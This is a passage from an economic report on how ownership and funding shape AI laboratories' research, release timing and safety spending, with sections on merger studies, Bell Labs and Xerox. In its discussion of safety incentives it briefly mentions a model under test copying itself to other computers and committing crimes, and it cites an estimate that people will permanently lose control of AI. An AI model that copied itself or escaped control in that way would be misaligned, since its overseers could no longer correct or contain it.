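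It is unclear whether an AI laboratory counts as a weak division. It does if judged by present profit, and the theory then implies that its owner gives it too much money. But it may be the company's strongest division if judged by its prospects, in which case older products may be taking money that it could use better. The equations don't distinguish these cases because θ stands for both present productivity and the return on new investment. The two can differ greatly for a laboratory, which may earn almost nothing now and a great deal later.

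Scharfstein and Stein note that their result still holds if managers in productive industries have better outside offers, as long as this effect is not too large. In AI it may be very large, because a researcher's best alternative is usually a rival laboratory. An owner may then give its researchers more compute than it otherwise would to keep them, because their field is strong and they can leave, which is the opposite of the reason in the theory.

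Dai, Giroud and colleagues (2024), in *A q Theory of Internal Capital Markets*, combined the hopeful and gloomy views and also considered how much cash the company holds. Studies of real conglomerates give some support to both views. In the combined theory, a company with plenty of cash does best by favouring its most productive division, while one short of cash does best by favouring its least risky division or selling a division. An owner short of cash might therefore protect its search business and cut its laboratory, even if it thought the laboratory had better prospects.

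This result depends on outside money being expensive, but Alphabet has so far been able to borrow and sell shares to keep building. The more relevant danger for Google DeepMind may be a fall in markets that makes borrowing expensive just as advertising income declines.

### When to release a new product

Arrow also compared what a monopolist and an independent inventor gain from the same invention. A monopolist whose profit rises from P to P′ gains only P′ − P. An independent inventor who licenses the invention to a competitive industry has no earlier profit to lose and, if the invention cuts costs enough, can collect all of P′ in royalties. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect, because part of the new profit only replaces the old.

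For example, suppose that buyers would take 100 units of a product if it were free, and one fewer for each dollar added to the price, and that an invention cuts the cost of making a unit from $60 to $10. The monopolist's profit rises from $400 to $2,025, a gain of $1,625. The independent inventor gains the full $2,025. Arrow proved that the independent inventor's gain is also larger for inventions that cut costs by less.

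A search company is in the monopolist's position if its chatbot answers questions that would otherwise have brought in advertising income. A start-up or a trading fund has no such income to lose. But Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent. He wrote that a firm with a temporary monopoly that newcomers can challenge with their own inventions is closer to the competitive case. Once other companies can build a good chatbot, the search company cannot preserve its old profit by waiting.

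Richard Gilbert and David Newbery developed this point in 1982. An established firm that expects a rival should compare its profit from the new product with what it would earn if the rival got there first. Suppose the firm earns 10 alone in the market, but if a rival enters, the firm earns 4 and the rival earns 3. Keeping the rival out is worth 6 to the established firm, and entering is worth only 3 to the rival, so the established firm will pay more to win the race. Their thesis, as Salant (1982) summarises it in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, is that this can happen even if the established firm is worse at research.

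Gilbert and Newbery's argument is about patents, which give the winner a legal right to exclude rivals, but a developer that launches a chatbot first gets no such right. Because a patent owner can exclude rivals without selling anything, the argument explains early research better than early release. It gives a search company a reason to launch early only if users are reluctant to switch chatbots.

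Salant showed that Gilbert and Newbery's argument rests on an unstated assumption that the winner cannot sell the patent afterwards. If the winner can sell it, a challenger that is better at research always wins the race. The closest parallel in AI is an established company buying a successful laboratory, as Google did with DeepMind, or buying shares in one, as Google did with Anthropic. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that Gilbert and Newbery also treat the result of research spending as certain, so even a tiny lead makes a rival give up. Research on general models is much less predictable, so a small lead should discourage rivals less.

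The table combines these arguments in an example with invented numbers. A new model would earn 10 for an owner but reduce the owner's existing profit by 8. It also carries a 5% chance of an incident that would cost the owner 60, which is an expected cost of 3.

| Who decides | Income from the new model | Existing profit lost by releasing it | Average cost of an incident | Net gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
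| Owner, before any rival launches | 10 | 8 | 3 | –1 |
| Owner, after a rival has launched | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Company with no other business and only 10 at stake | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

The owner at first holds the model back. Once a rival has launched a similar product, the owner loses the 8 either way and gains 7 by releasing. Critics tell roughly this story about Google before and after ChatGPT. The company with no other business releases from the start. It can lose at most the 10 it has in an incident, so its average loss is 0.5.

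The owner would gain 7 by releasing at once if it had no existing profit, and 2 if there were no risk of an incident. It waits only because it has both reasons, and an outsider who saw the delay could not tell how much each contributed. Existing profit accounts for 8 of the initial 10.5 gap between the owner and the other company, and the smaller company's inability to pay for the damage accounts for the other 2.5. Most of the apparent caution in this example is therefore protection of the old business, and it disappears when a rival launches, even though an incident is as likely as before.

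The owner would also stop waiting if it expected rivals to take just 2 of the 8 whether or not it released the new model, because releasing would then destroy only the other 6 and leave it with a gain of 1. Fear of a rival's launch could therefore lead the owner to release, just as an actual launch would. The example assumes, in the owner's favor, that the new model still earns 10 after a rival has arrived. If the rival took half of that income, the owner would gain 2 instead of 7, but it would still release.

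Companies that sell models face a replacement effect of their own, because each new model takes customers from their previous one. The effect is probably weak while several developers sell similar models, since a company that held back a new model would soon lose those customers to a competitor.

### How much care to take

With the same numbers, safety testing is worth more to the owner than to the smaller company, which has 10 at stake. If further tests reduced the chance of an incident from 5% to 1%, the owner would save 2.4 on average and the smaller company would save 0.4. Tests that cost 1 would therefore make financial sense for the owner but not for the smaller company, even though they would prevent the same harm.

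Steven Shavell set out the general argument in 1986. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. If x is spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, H the harm and A the company's assets, the company minimises x + p(x) × min(H, A). When H is larger than A, the company ignores the part of the harm it could not pay for and spends too little on care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, notes that studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence of this effect. Trout also notes that for companies with considerable assets, the effect matters only for large catastrophes.

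By this argument, an AI laboratory with a rich owner should be more careful than one without, but so should a laboratory with wealth of its own, whatever business produced it. Anthropic sells models, and its large reserves give it far more to lose than the company in the example. An owner, however, may place a laboratory in a separate company whose debts the owner does not have to pay.

The argument also requires courts to make the developer pay, which they can do only if victims can show who caused the harm. Some possible harms are also larger than any company's assets. A developer with more assets would still have more reason to be careful than a poorer one, but both would spend far less on precautions than the danger justified.

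The economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out an effect in the opposite direction. If an accident would bankrupt a company, the money it spends on preventing one comes out of what its victims would have received. Care is therefore cheap for the company, and it may even buy too much. Trout explains that this applies only to care that makes an accident less likely, not to care that makes it less harmful, and that it matters less the rarer the accident is. The effect is therefore little reassurance when a developer has little money and the chance of catastrophe is small.

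Customers also give a company some reason to prevent harm, but only certain kinds. Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt other people. Customers can pay less for a product they think is unsafe, or stop buying it. They have much less reason to react to the danger that a model under test will copy itself to other computers and commit crimes against strangers. Safety research also has the weakness that Nelson and Arrow found in basic research, because one company pays for it in advance and its rivals can use much of what it learns.

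Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examines the ordinary errors that do hurt business customers. One provider sells access to a general model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers the loss. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do and then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency can add safety training of its own, and the agencies then compete for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells, before the fee, is

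c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here n measures the provider's safety training and k measures the agency's own. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data are less useful for the agency's particular task. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a. The parameter b sets how expensive the remaining errors are, and β sets how quickly training reduces them. The provider pays nothing when an accident happens, so it gains from safety only because agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

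Tsoy finds that the provider may invest less than would maximise the combined profit of the provider and the agencies, because bargaining leaves it with only part of the gain. Competing agencies generally invest more than that level, because each hopes to take customers from the others. When the provider invests more, the agencies invest less, but the total never falls. The provider has more reason to invest when it serves more agencies, since the same training benefits all of them, and when it charges a flat subscription instead of charging per use. Combined profit is a poor measure of how much safety the public needs, so investment above the profit-maximising level is not necessarily excessive.

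In this analysis, a company that owned the provider and all the agencies would keep the whole gain from a safer model, which would give it a reason to invest more in safety. But its agencies would no longer compete with one another on safety, which would weaken its incentive to invest. Either effect can be larger, so the theory does not imply that an owner with many products will generally train safer models than a company that sells to outsiders.

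The main results concern a single provider, so they do not cover the race between laboratories, which critics of the industry worry about most. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks, treats the agencies as identical and assumes that the model is not useful enough to drive agencies that don't use it out of business. A legal minimum for safety raises investment in this setting, but a very strict one could make the provider leave the market.

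Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies catastrophic risk when a laboratory divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models stronger. In the baseline, capability research gets 50%, safety research 5% and customers 45%. The analysis covers the period from when AI can automate programming until it outperforms the top human experts, which lasts 18 months at full speed. In the main scenario, the chance that people permanently lose control of AI during this period is 75%. A regulator wants to reduce that chance by moving compute into safety research, but limits how much service customers lose and allows no stage of progress to be delayed by more than 12 months.

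The extra compute can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research slows progress, but less than proportionally, since halving capability research's share of compute leaves about 71% of the original pace. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time to learn before each stage arrives. But people are exposed to the danger at each stage for longer, and customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will free up when it ends.

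The cheaper source therefore depends on how much of the released compute customers can use. Gan finds that customers are the cheaper source if they would eventually receive more than 63.5% of the compute, and that capability research should contribute as well if customers would receive less. It is plausible that all the released compute can serve customers, which would raise their share to 95% and make them the cheaper source. It is also plausible that none of it can, perhaps because the developer built it for training, in which case their share would stay at 45% and capability research should contribute too.

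In a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, customers give up services worth about two months of average use, and the laboratory uses the extra safety compute early. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. Using the compute early helps because knowledge gained at the beginning reduces all the later danger. These probabilities are judgments about risk, not measurements. The laboratory's existing division of compute also matters. Gan notes that, according to one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went on things other than paying customers. With so much compute in research, a cut there causes less delay, and taking compute from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, even if customers could use everything that research released.

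Gan fixes the amount of compute in advance and counts the services that customers lose, but not the income that the developer loses. A company that depends on selling its models needs that income, whereas a parent-funded laboratory could ask its owner to replace it. The company that sells models would therefore have a financial reason to take safety compute from capability research, even where taking it from customers would be a smaller loss in Gan's terms. But it would also have a reason to protect capability research, because it would soon lose customers if its model were weaker. Gan considers only one laboratory and uses the 12-month limit in place of rivals, so the calculation cannot show which reason would be stronger.

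## Statistical studies of research inside firms

In theory, an owner has reasons to support a laboratory and reasons to neglect or misdirect it, and only data can show which matter more. There are too few AI laboratories to study statistically, but economists have studied large numbers of divisions inside ordinary companies. A few used events, such as an oil shock or a failed merger, that changed a division's owner or the owner's income for reasons that had little to do with the division. Most of these studies measure patents or capital expenditure, which are rough substitutes for research.

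### When the owner's main product does badly

In 1986 the price of oil fell by more than half. Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, used the fall to test whether companies invest less in their other divisions when their main business does badly. The study covered about 40 divisions outside the oil business, at 26 companies that depended on oil. Lamont compared each division's capital expenditure with the median in its industry, so that a bad year for chemicals, for example, would not look like an effect of the lower oil price. The divisions cut their investment significantly more than their industries did, and the cuts fell mainly on those that the rest of the company had subsidised in 1985. A laboratory funded by its parent company's search advertising is in much the same position as these divisions.

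In *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, Schnure (1997) re-examined the same 26 companies and disputed the explanation. If they had enough cash in 1985 and ran short in 1986, their cash flow must have fallen by more than their investment did. That happened at only twelve of them. Cash flow rose at six, seven cut investment by far more than their cash flow fell, and one invested more although its cash flow fell. DuPont cut capital expenditure by $309 million even though its cash flow rose by more than $750 million. Together the companies ended 1986 with $31.5 billion in cash and securities, over 25% more than a year earlier, and more than half of them bought back shares. Schnure concluded that only two appeared to have been short of cash, and that both had probably been short in 1985 as well.

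These figures make it hard to believe that the companies could not afford to support their other divisions. They weaken Lamont's basic finding less, because an owner may end a subsidy long before running out of cash, for example if it expects several poor years. Schnure thought the companies were responding to less profitable opportunities, but that explains cuts in oil drilling better than cuts in the divisions that Lamont had compared with their own industries.

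Another of Schnure's objections is harder to answer. Lamont found that in 1985 divisions invested more if their owner earned more of its cash from oil, but that this link disappeared in 1986. Schnure argued that if oil money had been paying for the investment, the owners that still had the most of it should have kept investing more. The oil shock is good evidence that a subsidised division's budget can fall along with its owner's main market, but weak evidence about why. It suggests that an owner's large cash reserve does not guarantee an AI laboratory's research budget.

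### Research after a takeover

Seru (2014), in *Firm boundaries matter*, studied what happens to research when a conglomerate buys a firm by comparing firms that conglomerates bought in friendly mergers with firms whose mergers fell through. Comparing the bought firms with firms in general would mislead, because conglomerates may pick firms with promising ideas, or firms that have already developed their one big idea. Seru read press reports on each failed merger and included only the mergers that had collapsed for reasons unrelated to research, such as the stock market crash of 1987.

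Economists call the method difference-in-differences. Suppose each patent of the purchased firms receives 10 citations from later patents before the merger and 5 after it, while the figure for firms whose mergers failed falls from 10 to 9. The purchased firms lost 5 and the others lost 1, so the estimated effect of the merger is a loss of 4 citations per patent. That estimate is right only if citations would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the mergers.

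Seru found that firms bought by conglomerates later produced fewer patents than the targets of failed mergers. The novelty of their patents, measured by the average number of later citations, fell by about 60% relative to those targets. Firms that merged without becoming part of a conglomerate showed no such fall, which suggests that the disruption of a merger is not enough to cause it. The fall was larger when the buyer already had an active internal capital market, meaning that its head office readily moved money between divisions.

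Seru's explanation is that researchers understand a novel project much better than head office does. If head office might take their money away, they have a reason to exaggerate the project's prospects. Head office expects this and becomes reluctant to fund novel projects. The power to move money, which Stein saw as the advantage of an internal capital market, would then discourage unusual research.

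Most of the decline came from inventors who stayed. The impact of the average inventor's patents fell by more than half after a merger. Many inventors left, but they left at a similar rate when the merger failed. The buyers did not lose value compared with buyers whose mergers failed, perhaps because they moved some research elsewhere. They formed more alliances and joint ventures with other companies, and the buyers that did so accounted for about 40% of the decline.

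Seru also found that conglomerates with more novel research tend to let their divisions control their own research budgets. This is only an association, and it seems to conflict with another study. *The Organization of R&D in American Corporations* (Arora, Belenzon and Rios, 2011) found that centralised research was more scientific, covered a broader range of subjects and had more technical impact. Companies that decentralised their research spent less on it and got fewer patents for the money, although their sales grew faster. The two findings could both be true if researchers mainly need a secure budget, since a central laboratory with its own budget does not have to compete with product divisions for money every year. Centralised research was also more common in companies with a narrow range of businesses, whereas Seru studied conglomerates.

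Koh, Wang and You (2020) challenge this more directly in *The Bright Side of Diversification*, which repeated the merger comparison and also followed the buyers. Comparing the three years before a merger with the three years after, they confirmed that the purchased firms did worse, by about four patents a year. But the buyers gained nearly 18 patents a year relative to buyers whose deals fell through, and they still gained when the count excluded patents from the newly acquired divisions. Koh and colleagues think the buyers gained because divisions of one company share knowledge that separate companies would keep from each other. Conglomerates did best when their divisions used similar technologies or when a senior executive coordinated their research.

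The gain at the buyers does not contradict Seru's result on novelty. Buyers are often much larger than the firms they buy, so 18 extra patents may be a small proportional increase. The buyers' total citations rose too, but a larger number of ordinary patents would also raise that total. Koh and colleagues also found no sign that conglomerates file more patents in technologies that are new to them. A large owner may make better use of its researchers' discoveries while giving them less freedom to explore unexpected areas.

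An owner can also change what its researchers work on. *Specialized Investments and Firms’ Boundaries* used the text of patents to follow the same lead inventors before and after a merger. Their patents became 28.9% to 46.8% more specific to those of the buyer's inventors, measured against a group of companies that could have bought the firm but did not. This suggests another explanation for Seru's figures. Outsiders may cite a patent less because it deals with the buyer's particular problems, which may also make it more valuable to the buyer.

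Evidence from the drug industry is less encouraging about whether researchers stay. Ornaghi and Cassi (2026), in *Acquisitions, inventors’ turnover, and innovation*, traced the careers of inventors at drug companies between 1978 and 2015. An acquisition raised the share of the purchased firm's inventors who stopped patenting by 7.6 to 17.5 percentage points, and the share who moved to another company by 12.2 to 18.9 points. The most productive inventors were affected too. Those who moved produced about two fewer patents (30% fewer) than similar inventors elsewhere, so their new employers' gains did not fully offset the old employers' losses.

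Seru found no extra departures because he compared the firms with others that had also been through a takeover bid, which can itself unsettle staff. Ornaghi and Cassi compared the inventors with inventors at firms that had not been part of any attempted merger or takeover. Their figures may better reflect the full harm a takeover does to a laboratory, but they are more open to the objection that buyers choose firms already in difficulty. Controlling for the firms' finances barely changed the results.

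Inventors who stayed at the purchased drug firms produced nearly one patent fewer than comparable inventors. Almost all of that loss came from those who did not work with the buyer's staff. Those who did work with them lost very little. Working closely with the owner's existing teams may therefore help new researchers stay productive, but it would probably also expose them to the owner's problems. A laboratory may have to give up some independence to stay productive under an owner.

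Another possible cause of the decline is that mergers leave inventors with fewer employers to choose from. *Monopolizing Minds* (He and Xue, 2025) used American census data and found that inventors produced fewer patents, earned less and changed jobs less often when a merger further concentrated an already concentrated labour market. This does not easily explain Seru's result. A merger between firms in the same business should usually reduce the choice of employers more than a conglomerate's purchase does, but Seru found no fall in novelty after mergers of that kind. Leading AI researchers also seem unlikely to face this problem while several rich laboratories compete to hire them.

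### When outside money becomes scarce

The case for owners looks better when lenders and investors become cautious. In *Resource Allocation within Firms and Financial Market Dislocation*, Matvos and Seru (2011) studied American conglomerates from 1980 to 2006. They modelled how a head office divides money among its divisions and fitted the model to the companies' actual decisions. In the model, head office wants profit but also prefers its divisions to do about equally well. The estimates imply that it treats a weak division as though it were 12% more productive than it is, and a strong one as though it were 9% less productive. This fits Scharfstein and Stein's theory that strong divisions subsidise weak ones.

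The cost of this habit has to be weighed against the cost of outside money. Matvos and Seru measured stress in financial markets by the gap between the interest rate banks charge each other and the rate on short-term US government debt. Below one percentage point, the gap made little difference. At two points, outside finance cost over 250% more, and the ability to move money inside the company became much more valuable. In their model of the 2007–08 financial crisis, better use of money inside conglomerates offset 16% to 30% of the stress, compared with firms with only one division.

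In normal times, conglomerates adjusted a division's investment to its prospects less than independent firms did, but the difference narrowed when credit was tight. In a crisis, head offices moved money towards the divisions with better opportunities rather than sheltering every division. A laboratory could therefore lose funding, and would gain it only if its owner still thought its prospects were good. Matvos and Seru had to judge each division's opportunities from the market value of independent firms in its industry. For Google DeepMind, those firms would most obviously be Anthropic and OpenAI, whose value would probably fall in the same crisis.

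*The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, a survey of finance chiefs, also found that companies tend to divide capital fairly equally among their divisions, even when they have active internal capital markets. Top managers rely heavily on their opinion of a division's manager, and they let divisions spend substantial parts of the budget without approval. A laboratory's funding may therefore depend as much on head office's confidence in the person who runs it as on any forecast of its returns.

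Companies that depend on a single project can have too much money as well as too little. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Small companies with one main drug were more likely than established companies to move it from the first phase of trials to the second, but their second-phase results were much worse. The pattern was strongest among small companies with large cash reserves. Managers with nothing else to work on seem to have kept weak projects going, whereas a company with several drugs could switch to another. The small companies' more limited experience may also explain some of their poor results. A company that sells general models can drop a research method more easily than a one-drug company can drop its drug, but it would have just as much trouble concluding that general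 models are the wrong business.

### The decline of science in large companies

A rich owner with many uses for research may still decide that it is not worth paying for. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018) examined large American companies between 1980 and 2006. Company scientists in a range of industries published less over time. Investors came to place less value on a company's scientific research, while the value they placed on its patents held steady. Arora and colleagues judged that changes in publishing habits, such as greater secrecy, were unlikely to be the main cause. Science also remained useful, since companies' inventions still drew on it.

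Arora and Belenzon (2023) extended the figures to 2015 in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*. Between 1980 and 2015, publications relative to sales fell by about half, while patents relative to sales rose slightly overall. The publication ratio would fall if sales grew faster than research, but other measures also suggest a shift away from research. Basic and applied research made up about 30% of American companies' research and development spending in 1985 and less than 20% in 2015, with development making up the rest.

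A broad technological base was evidently not enough to sustain basic research at DuPont, the company Nelson used as his example for the theory that a firm with many products will fund such research. In the 1960s, DuPont scientists published more in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech researchers combined. The company's output of scientific articles fell from 749 in 1994 to 245 in 2015, even though its patents roughly doubled between 1994 and 2012.

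One possible reason is that rivals were getting more of the benefit from companies' published research. Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer compared how often a company's own patents cited its research with how often its rivals' patents did. The two rates were similar in 1985, but by 2015 rivals cited the research about twice as often as the company did. Companies that publish must weigh their own use of a discovery against the help it gives competitors, and this trade-off had worsened. The same group later found that companies invested less in following up their research when patents on inventions linked to it became weaker.

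These studies do not isolate the effect of the funding source. The long decline also coincided with more university research, the growth of venture-backed start-ups and a fall in the share of American government contracts that rewarded successful research with guaranteed orders. But the reasoning about rivals applies however a company is funded. It suggests that Google would have reason to publish less once competitors could use its research to build products that threatened search, and that a company selling models would have that reason from the start.

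Arora and Belenzon name AI as a field where corporate laboratories still flourish. Their history suggests why, since the companies most inclined to invest in science in the 1920s and 1930s were those whose technology was ahead of what American universities were studying. The cost of compute has similarly left universities behind companies in AI. Large companies can also combine different kinds of expertise on one project. For Google Translate, software engineers rewrote the scientists' code, hardware engineers adapted chips and database engineers handled the data. A start-up would find this harder, though Anthropic and OpenAI are now large enough to employ all these specialists.

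### How far the results apply to AI laboratories

None of these studies measured release dates or spending on preventing harm, so they are mainly evidence about the choice and quality of research. Patents are a poor measure even of these at AI laboratories, which often publish their ideas or keep them secret instead. A patent count would greatly understate the importance of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Three years after a merger is also a short time to judge a laboratory whose founders expect their main project to take decades.

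The merger studies apply best to laboratories that an owner bought, such as DeepMind and xAI, rather than to DeepSeek, which grew out of its founder's hedge fund. Whether Google's purchase of DeepMind was a diversifying merger depends on how the companies are classified, which economists usually do by official industry codes. Both companies developed software, so a study like Seru's might have put the deal among those that did no harm. SpaceX's purchase of xAI looks much more like the mergers after which research became less novel.

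Google bought DeepMind largely for its researchers, whereas drug companies usually buy other companies for their products and patents. An owner that buys a company for its staff has more reason to keep them, but may not succeed. Ornaghi and Cassi cite two studies of American technology start-ups which found that people who joined a company through an acquisition were more likely to leave than its regular hires. The difference was greatest among senior, highly educated and well-paid staff, whose departure would harm an AI laboratory most.

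The oil companies' other divisions also mattered less to them than AI now does to Google or Meta. If advertising income fell, a company that saw AI as necessary to the future of its main product might cut almost everything else first. But Alphabet and Meta now spend so much on data centres that they could hardly make large savings without cutting that spending. The laboratory might keep its researchers and still lose much of the compute it had expected to use.

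## Histories of Bell Labs and Xerox PARC

People who argue about what a rich owner does for research most often cite Bell Labs and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, or PARC. Telephone charges funded Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor, and Xerox's photocopier business funded PARC, where researchers built a personal computer in the early 1970s. Most statistical studies follow a laboratory for a few years, but histories of these two cover decades and show which inventions the owner used, which it neglected and sometimes why. But two famous cases cannot show what usually happens, partly because historians rarely write about rich companies' laboratories that invented nothing important.

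### Why companies built laboratories

In the nineteenth century, large American companies mostly bought inventions from outsiders. In 1885 the head of the patent department at American Bell Telephone, a forerunner of AT&T, wrote that it would never "pay commercially" to employ professional inventors.

Arora and Belenzon give several reasons why companies changed their minds. Some technologies had become too complicated for a company to buy and use without its own scientists. In the 1910s, DuPont repeatedly failed to make rayon from British patents and eventually had to form a joint venture with a British company that knew how. Foreign science also threatened established products. General Electric founded its research laboratory in 1900 after German chemists invented rivals to its light bulb. Later, stricter antitrust enforcement made it harder to grow by buying other companies, so companies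 had more reason to develop new products in their own laboratories.

Much of this research began as a way to defend an existing business. AT&T turned to internal research after 1907 and set up Bell Labs as a separate company in 1925.

### How telephone charges paid for Bell Labs

In 1956 AT&T controlled 98% of America's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of its local ones. Its local operating companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing company. AT&T charged the operating companies a small percentage of their revenue and spent part of that money on basic research. Western Electric paid Bell Labs to design equipment and recovered the cost in its prices, so telephone customers ultimately paid for both the research and the design work.

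Regulation made this income unusually steady. Regulators let a telephone company charge enough to cover its costs and earn a permitted return on its assets. A company with assets of $1,000, a permitted return of 7% and costs of $500 could charge $570. If it spent another $10 on research and the regulators accepted the cost, it could charge $580, and its profit would still be $70. If it then cut the research, its profit would rise only until the regulators lowered its prices at their next review. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) concludes that AT&T had little incentive to cut research. Between 1966 and 1982, the whole group spent a nearly constant 2% to 3% of its revenue on research and development. Bell Labs had grown along with that revenue, from 6,000 staff in 1950 to 15,000 in 1965.

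No owner of an AI laboratory has such a guarantee. If Google spends more on Gemini, no regulator lets it raise the price of advertising to make up the difference.

Steady funding let Bell Labs study a wide range of subjects. Its first head of research listed fields from metallurgy and optics to "physiology, of psychology and meteorology", because nobody knew which of them would help with telephones. Bell Labs was acting on Nelson's argument for basic research decades before Nelson published it. AT&T left many of the results unused. In 1934 government investigators found that the group owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used the inventions in only 4,225 of them. Some of the unused patents may still have helped keep competitors away.

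The transistor came out of Bell Labs' efforts to improve the telephone network. Long-distance calls needed amplifiers, whose vacuum tubes used a lot of power and burned out, and exchanges connected calls with slow mechanical switches. Managers hoped that a solid material could replace both the tubes and the switches. Researchers at Purdue University and General Electric were studying similar materials, but Arora and Belenzon argue that only Bell Labs had the necessary mix of physicists, chemists and metallurgists. Western Electric had made semiconductor parts for radar during the war, so its metallurgists already knew how to purify the materials and add traces of other elements. An owner in an unrelated business could have funded the research but would have lacked this experience.

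Andrew Odlyzko, a former Bell Labs researcher whom Arora and Belenzon quote, thought that the link with the telephone business made the researchers' "wild goose chases" less wild but was loose enough to let them work on long-term problems. The transistor fits this description well, though a former employee may remember the place kindly.

### What AT&T held back or declined

By 1934 the Bell Labs engineer Clarence Hickman had built an answering machine that recorded messages magnetically, but AT&T did not offer it to customers. The historian Mark Clark, who studied the company's records, found that executives feared people would stop using the telephone for private or delicate matters if someone might be recording them. This is close to a pure case of the replacement effect, since the new product threatened AT&T's existing income from calls.

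AT&T's rejection of packet switching is a less clear-cut case. In packet switching, a network divides a message into small blocks, sends them separately and reassembles them at the other end. Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, proposed such a network in the early 1960s because it could survive the loss of many of its parts. AT&T's engineers told him it would not work. In the early 1970s the government offered to let AT&T take over ARPANET, the packet-switched network from which the internet grew, but AT&T declined because the technology did not fit its own network.

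AT&T may have been protecting its business, but its engineers had also spent their careers on a system that holds a line open throughout each call, and many of them probably believed what they told Baran. AT&T did not suppress an invention of its own in this case, since others were free to build the network and did.

The regulation that kept research money steady may also have made AT&T slow to launch products. Regulators could limit the profit from a successful new service, but AT&T would take the blame if the new service damaged the existing one. Few competitors could win customers from AT&T while it delayed. Its operating companies refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made, so a rival with a better telephone could not reach most customers.

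### The 1956 decree

In January 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against the separation. The government and AT&T settled in January 1956 through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. AT&T kept Western Electric but could not enter any business other than telecommunications. It also had to license all its existing patents without charge. There were 7,820 of them, or 1.3% of all patents in force in the United States.

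Watzinger and colleagues measured the effect by counting citations, because a company that builds on an earlier patent has to cite it even if the licence is free. They compared 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with other patents from the same year and technical field that had the same number of citations by 1949. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited each Bell patent about 0.135 times a year, 17% more than the 0.115 expected from the comparison group. The rise began a year before the decree, probably because AT&T had already proposed free or cheap licensing in 1954 and other companies expected it.

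Most of the increase came from young, small companies and individual inventors, whose citations rose by 32%, compared with 6% for other companies. Four large companies that already had licensing agreements with AT&T showed no increase. If interest in Bell's technologies had been growing for some other reason, these four should have cited the patents more too, so the decree was probably the cause.

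The gain was entirely outside telecommunications equipment. AT&T's operating companies still bought from Western Electric, so free patents were of little use to a competing equipment maker. In the published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) again found a lasting increase in innovation only outside that sector. By the same reasoning, open weights would probably help a developer's rivals least in markets where the developer also controls access to customers.

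Bell Labs kept growing after the decree. It patented slightly less than expected from the growth of other companies in the same fields, but its research shifted towards telecommunications, the only business in which AT&T could now use the results. Regulation protected the size of the research budget, while AT&T's range of businesses influenced what the researchers studied. Although Bell Labs is only one case, it supports Nelson's theory better than the statistics on conglomerates do, because a court narrowed AT&T's range of businesses.

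### After the 1984 break-up

A second antitrust case ended with AT&T giving up its local operating companies on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept Bell Labs but lost the fees those companies had paid, and it had to fund research with revenue from long-distance calls and equipment, where it faced competitors.

Figures from Arora and Belenzon suggest that AT&T then moved money from science to product development, although the common account is that its research budget collapsed. Between the 1980s and the 1990s, AT&T's scientific papers fell by 46%, from 1,889 a year to 1,028, while its papers per dollar of research and development spending fell by 58%. Together, these figures imply that spending rose by about 30%, though this estimate is rough because it compares whole decades and the group's accounts changed with the break-up.

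In 1996 AT&T separated its equipment business, including most of Bell Labs, into a new company called Lucent. AT&T's research and development spending fell from $4.1 billion in 1995 to $640 million in 1996, mainly because most of the laboratory now belonged to Lucent. Between the 1990s and the 2000s, Lucent's papers fell by 47% while its papers per dollar fell by only 9%, which implies a real cut in spending of about 40%. The market for telecommunications equipment crashed in 2001, and Lucent had no other large business to support the laboratory.

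The break-up cannot be the whole explanation, because companies that were not broken up also cut back on scientific research. General Electric's annual sales grew from about $25 billion in 1980 to $100 billion in 1998. Over nearly the same period, the number of PhDs at its central laboratory fell from 1,649 to 475.

Arora and Belenzon think competition had made research harder to profit from. They quote Odlyzko's comparison of two discoveries. Xerography, the copying process behind Xerox, dates from 1937. So few others took an interest in it that Xerox could patent a range of related techniques around 1950, when it began selling the technology. After IBM announced high-temperature superconductivity in 1987, other groups made important further discoveries within weeks.

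Investors had also begun pressing companies to sell unrelated businesses, so companies had fewer uses for unexpected research results. Looser antitrust enforcement made it easier to buy inventions by buying the companies that owned them. Ralph Gomory, a former head of research at IBM, told Arora and Belenzon that when talking to investors, IBM had played down a microscope that won its researchers a Nobel Prize, for fear that the share price would fall. Competitors also copy AI developers quickly, but for now investors want the developers to spend more on research.

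### Copier profits and the founding of PARC

Xerox made its money through unusual pricing. Its 914 copier cost about $2,000 to make when office copiers typically sold for $300, and Kodak, General Electric and IBM all declined to market it. Xerox, then a small company called Haloid, leased it to customers from 1959 for $95 a month, which included 2,000 copies. Each further copy cost 4 cents. In *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation*, Chesbrough and Rosenbloom (2002) report that customers made an average of 2,000 copies a day. At that rate, the bill for a month with 20 working days was $1,615, so before service costs a machine could recover its manufacturing cost in less than six weeks. The company's annual revenue grew from $30 million to $2.5 billion by 1972.

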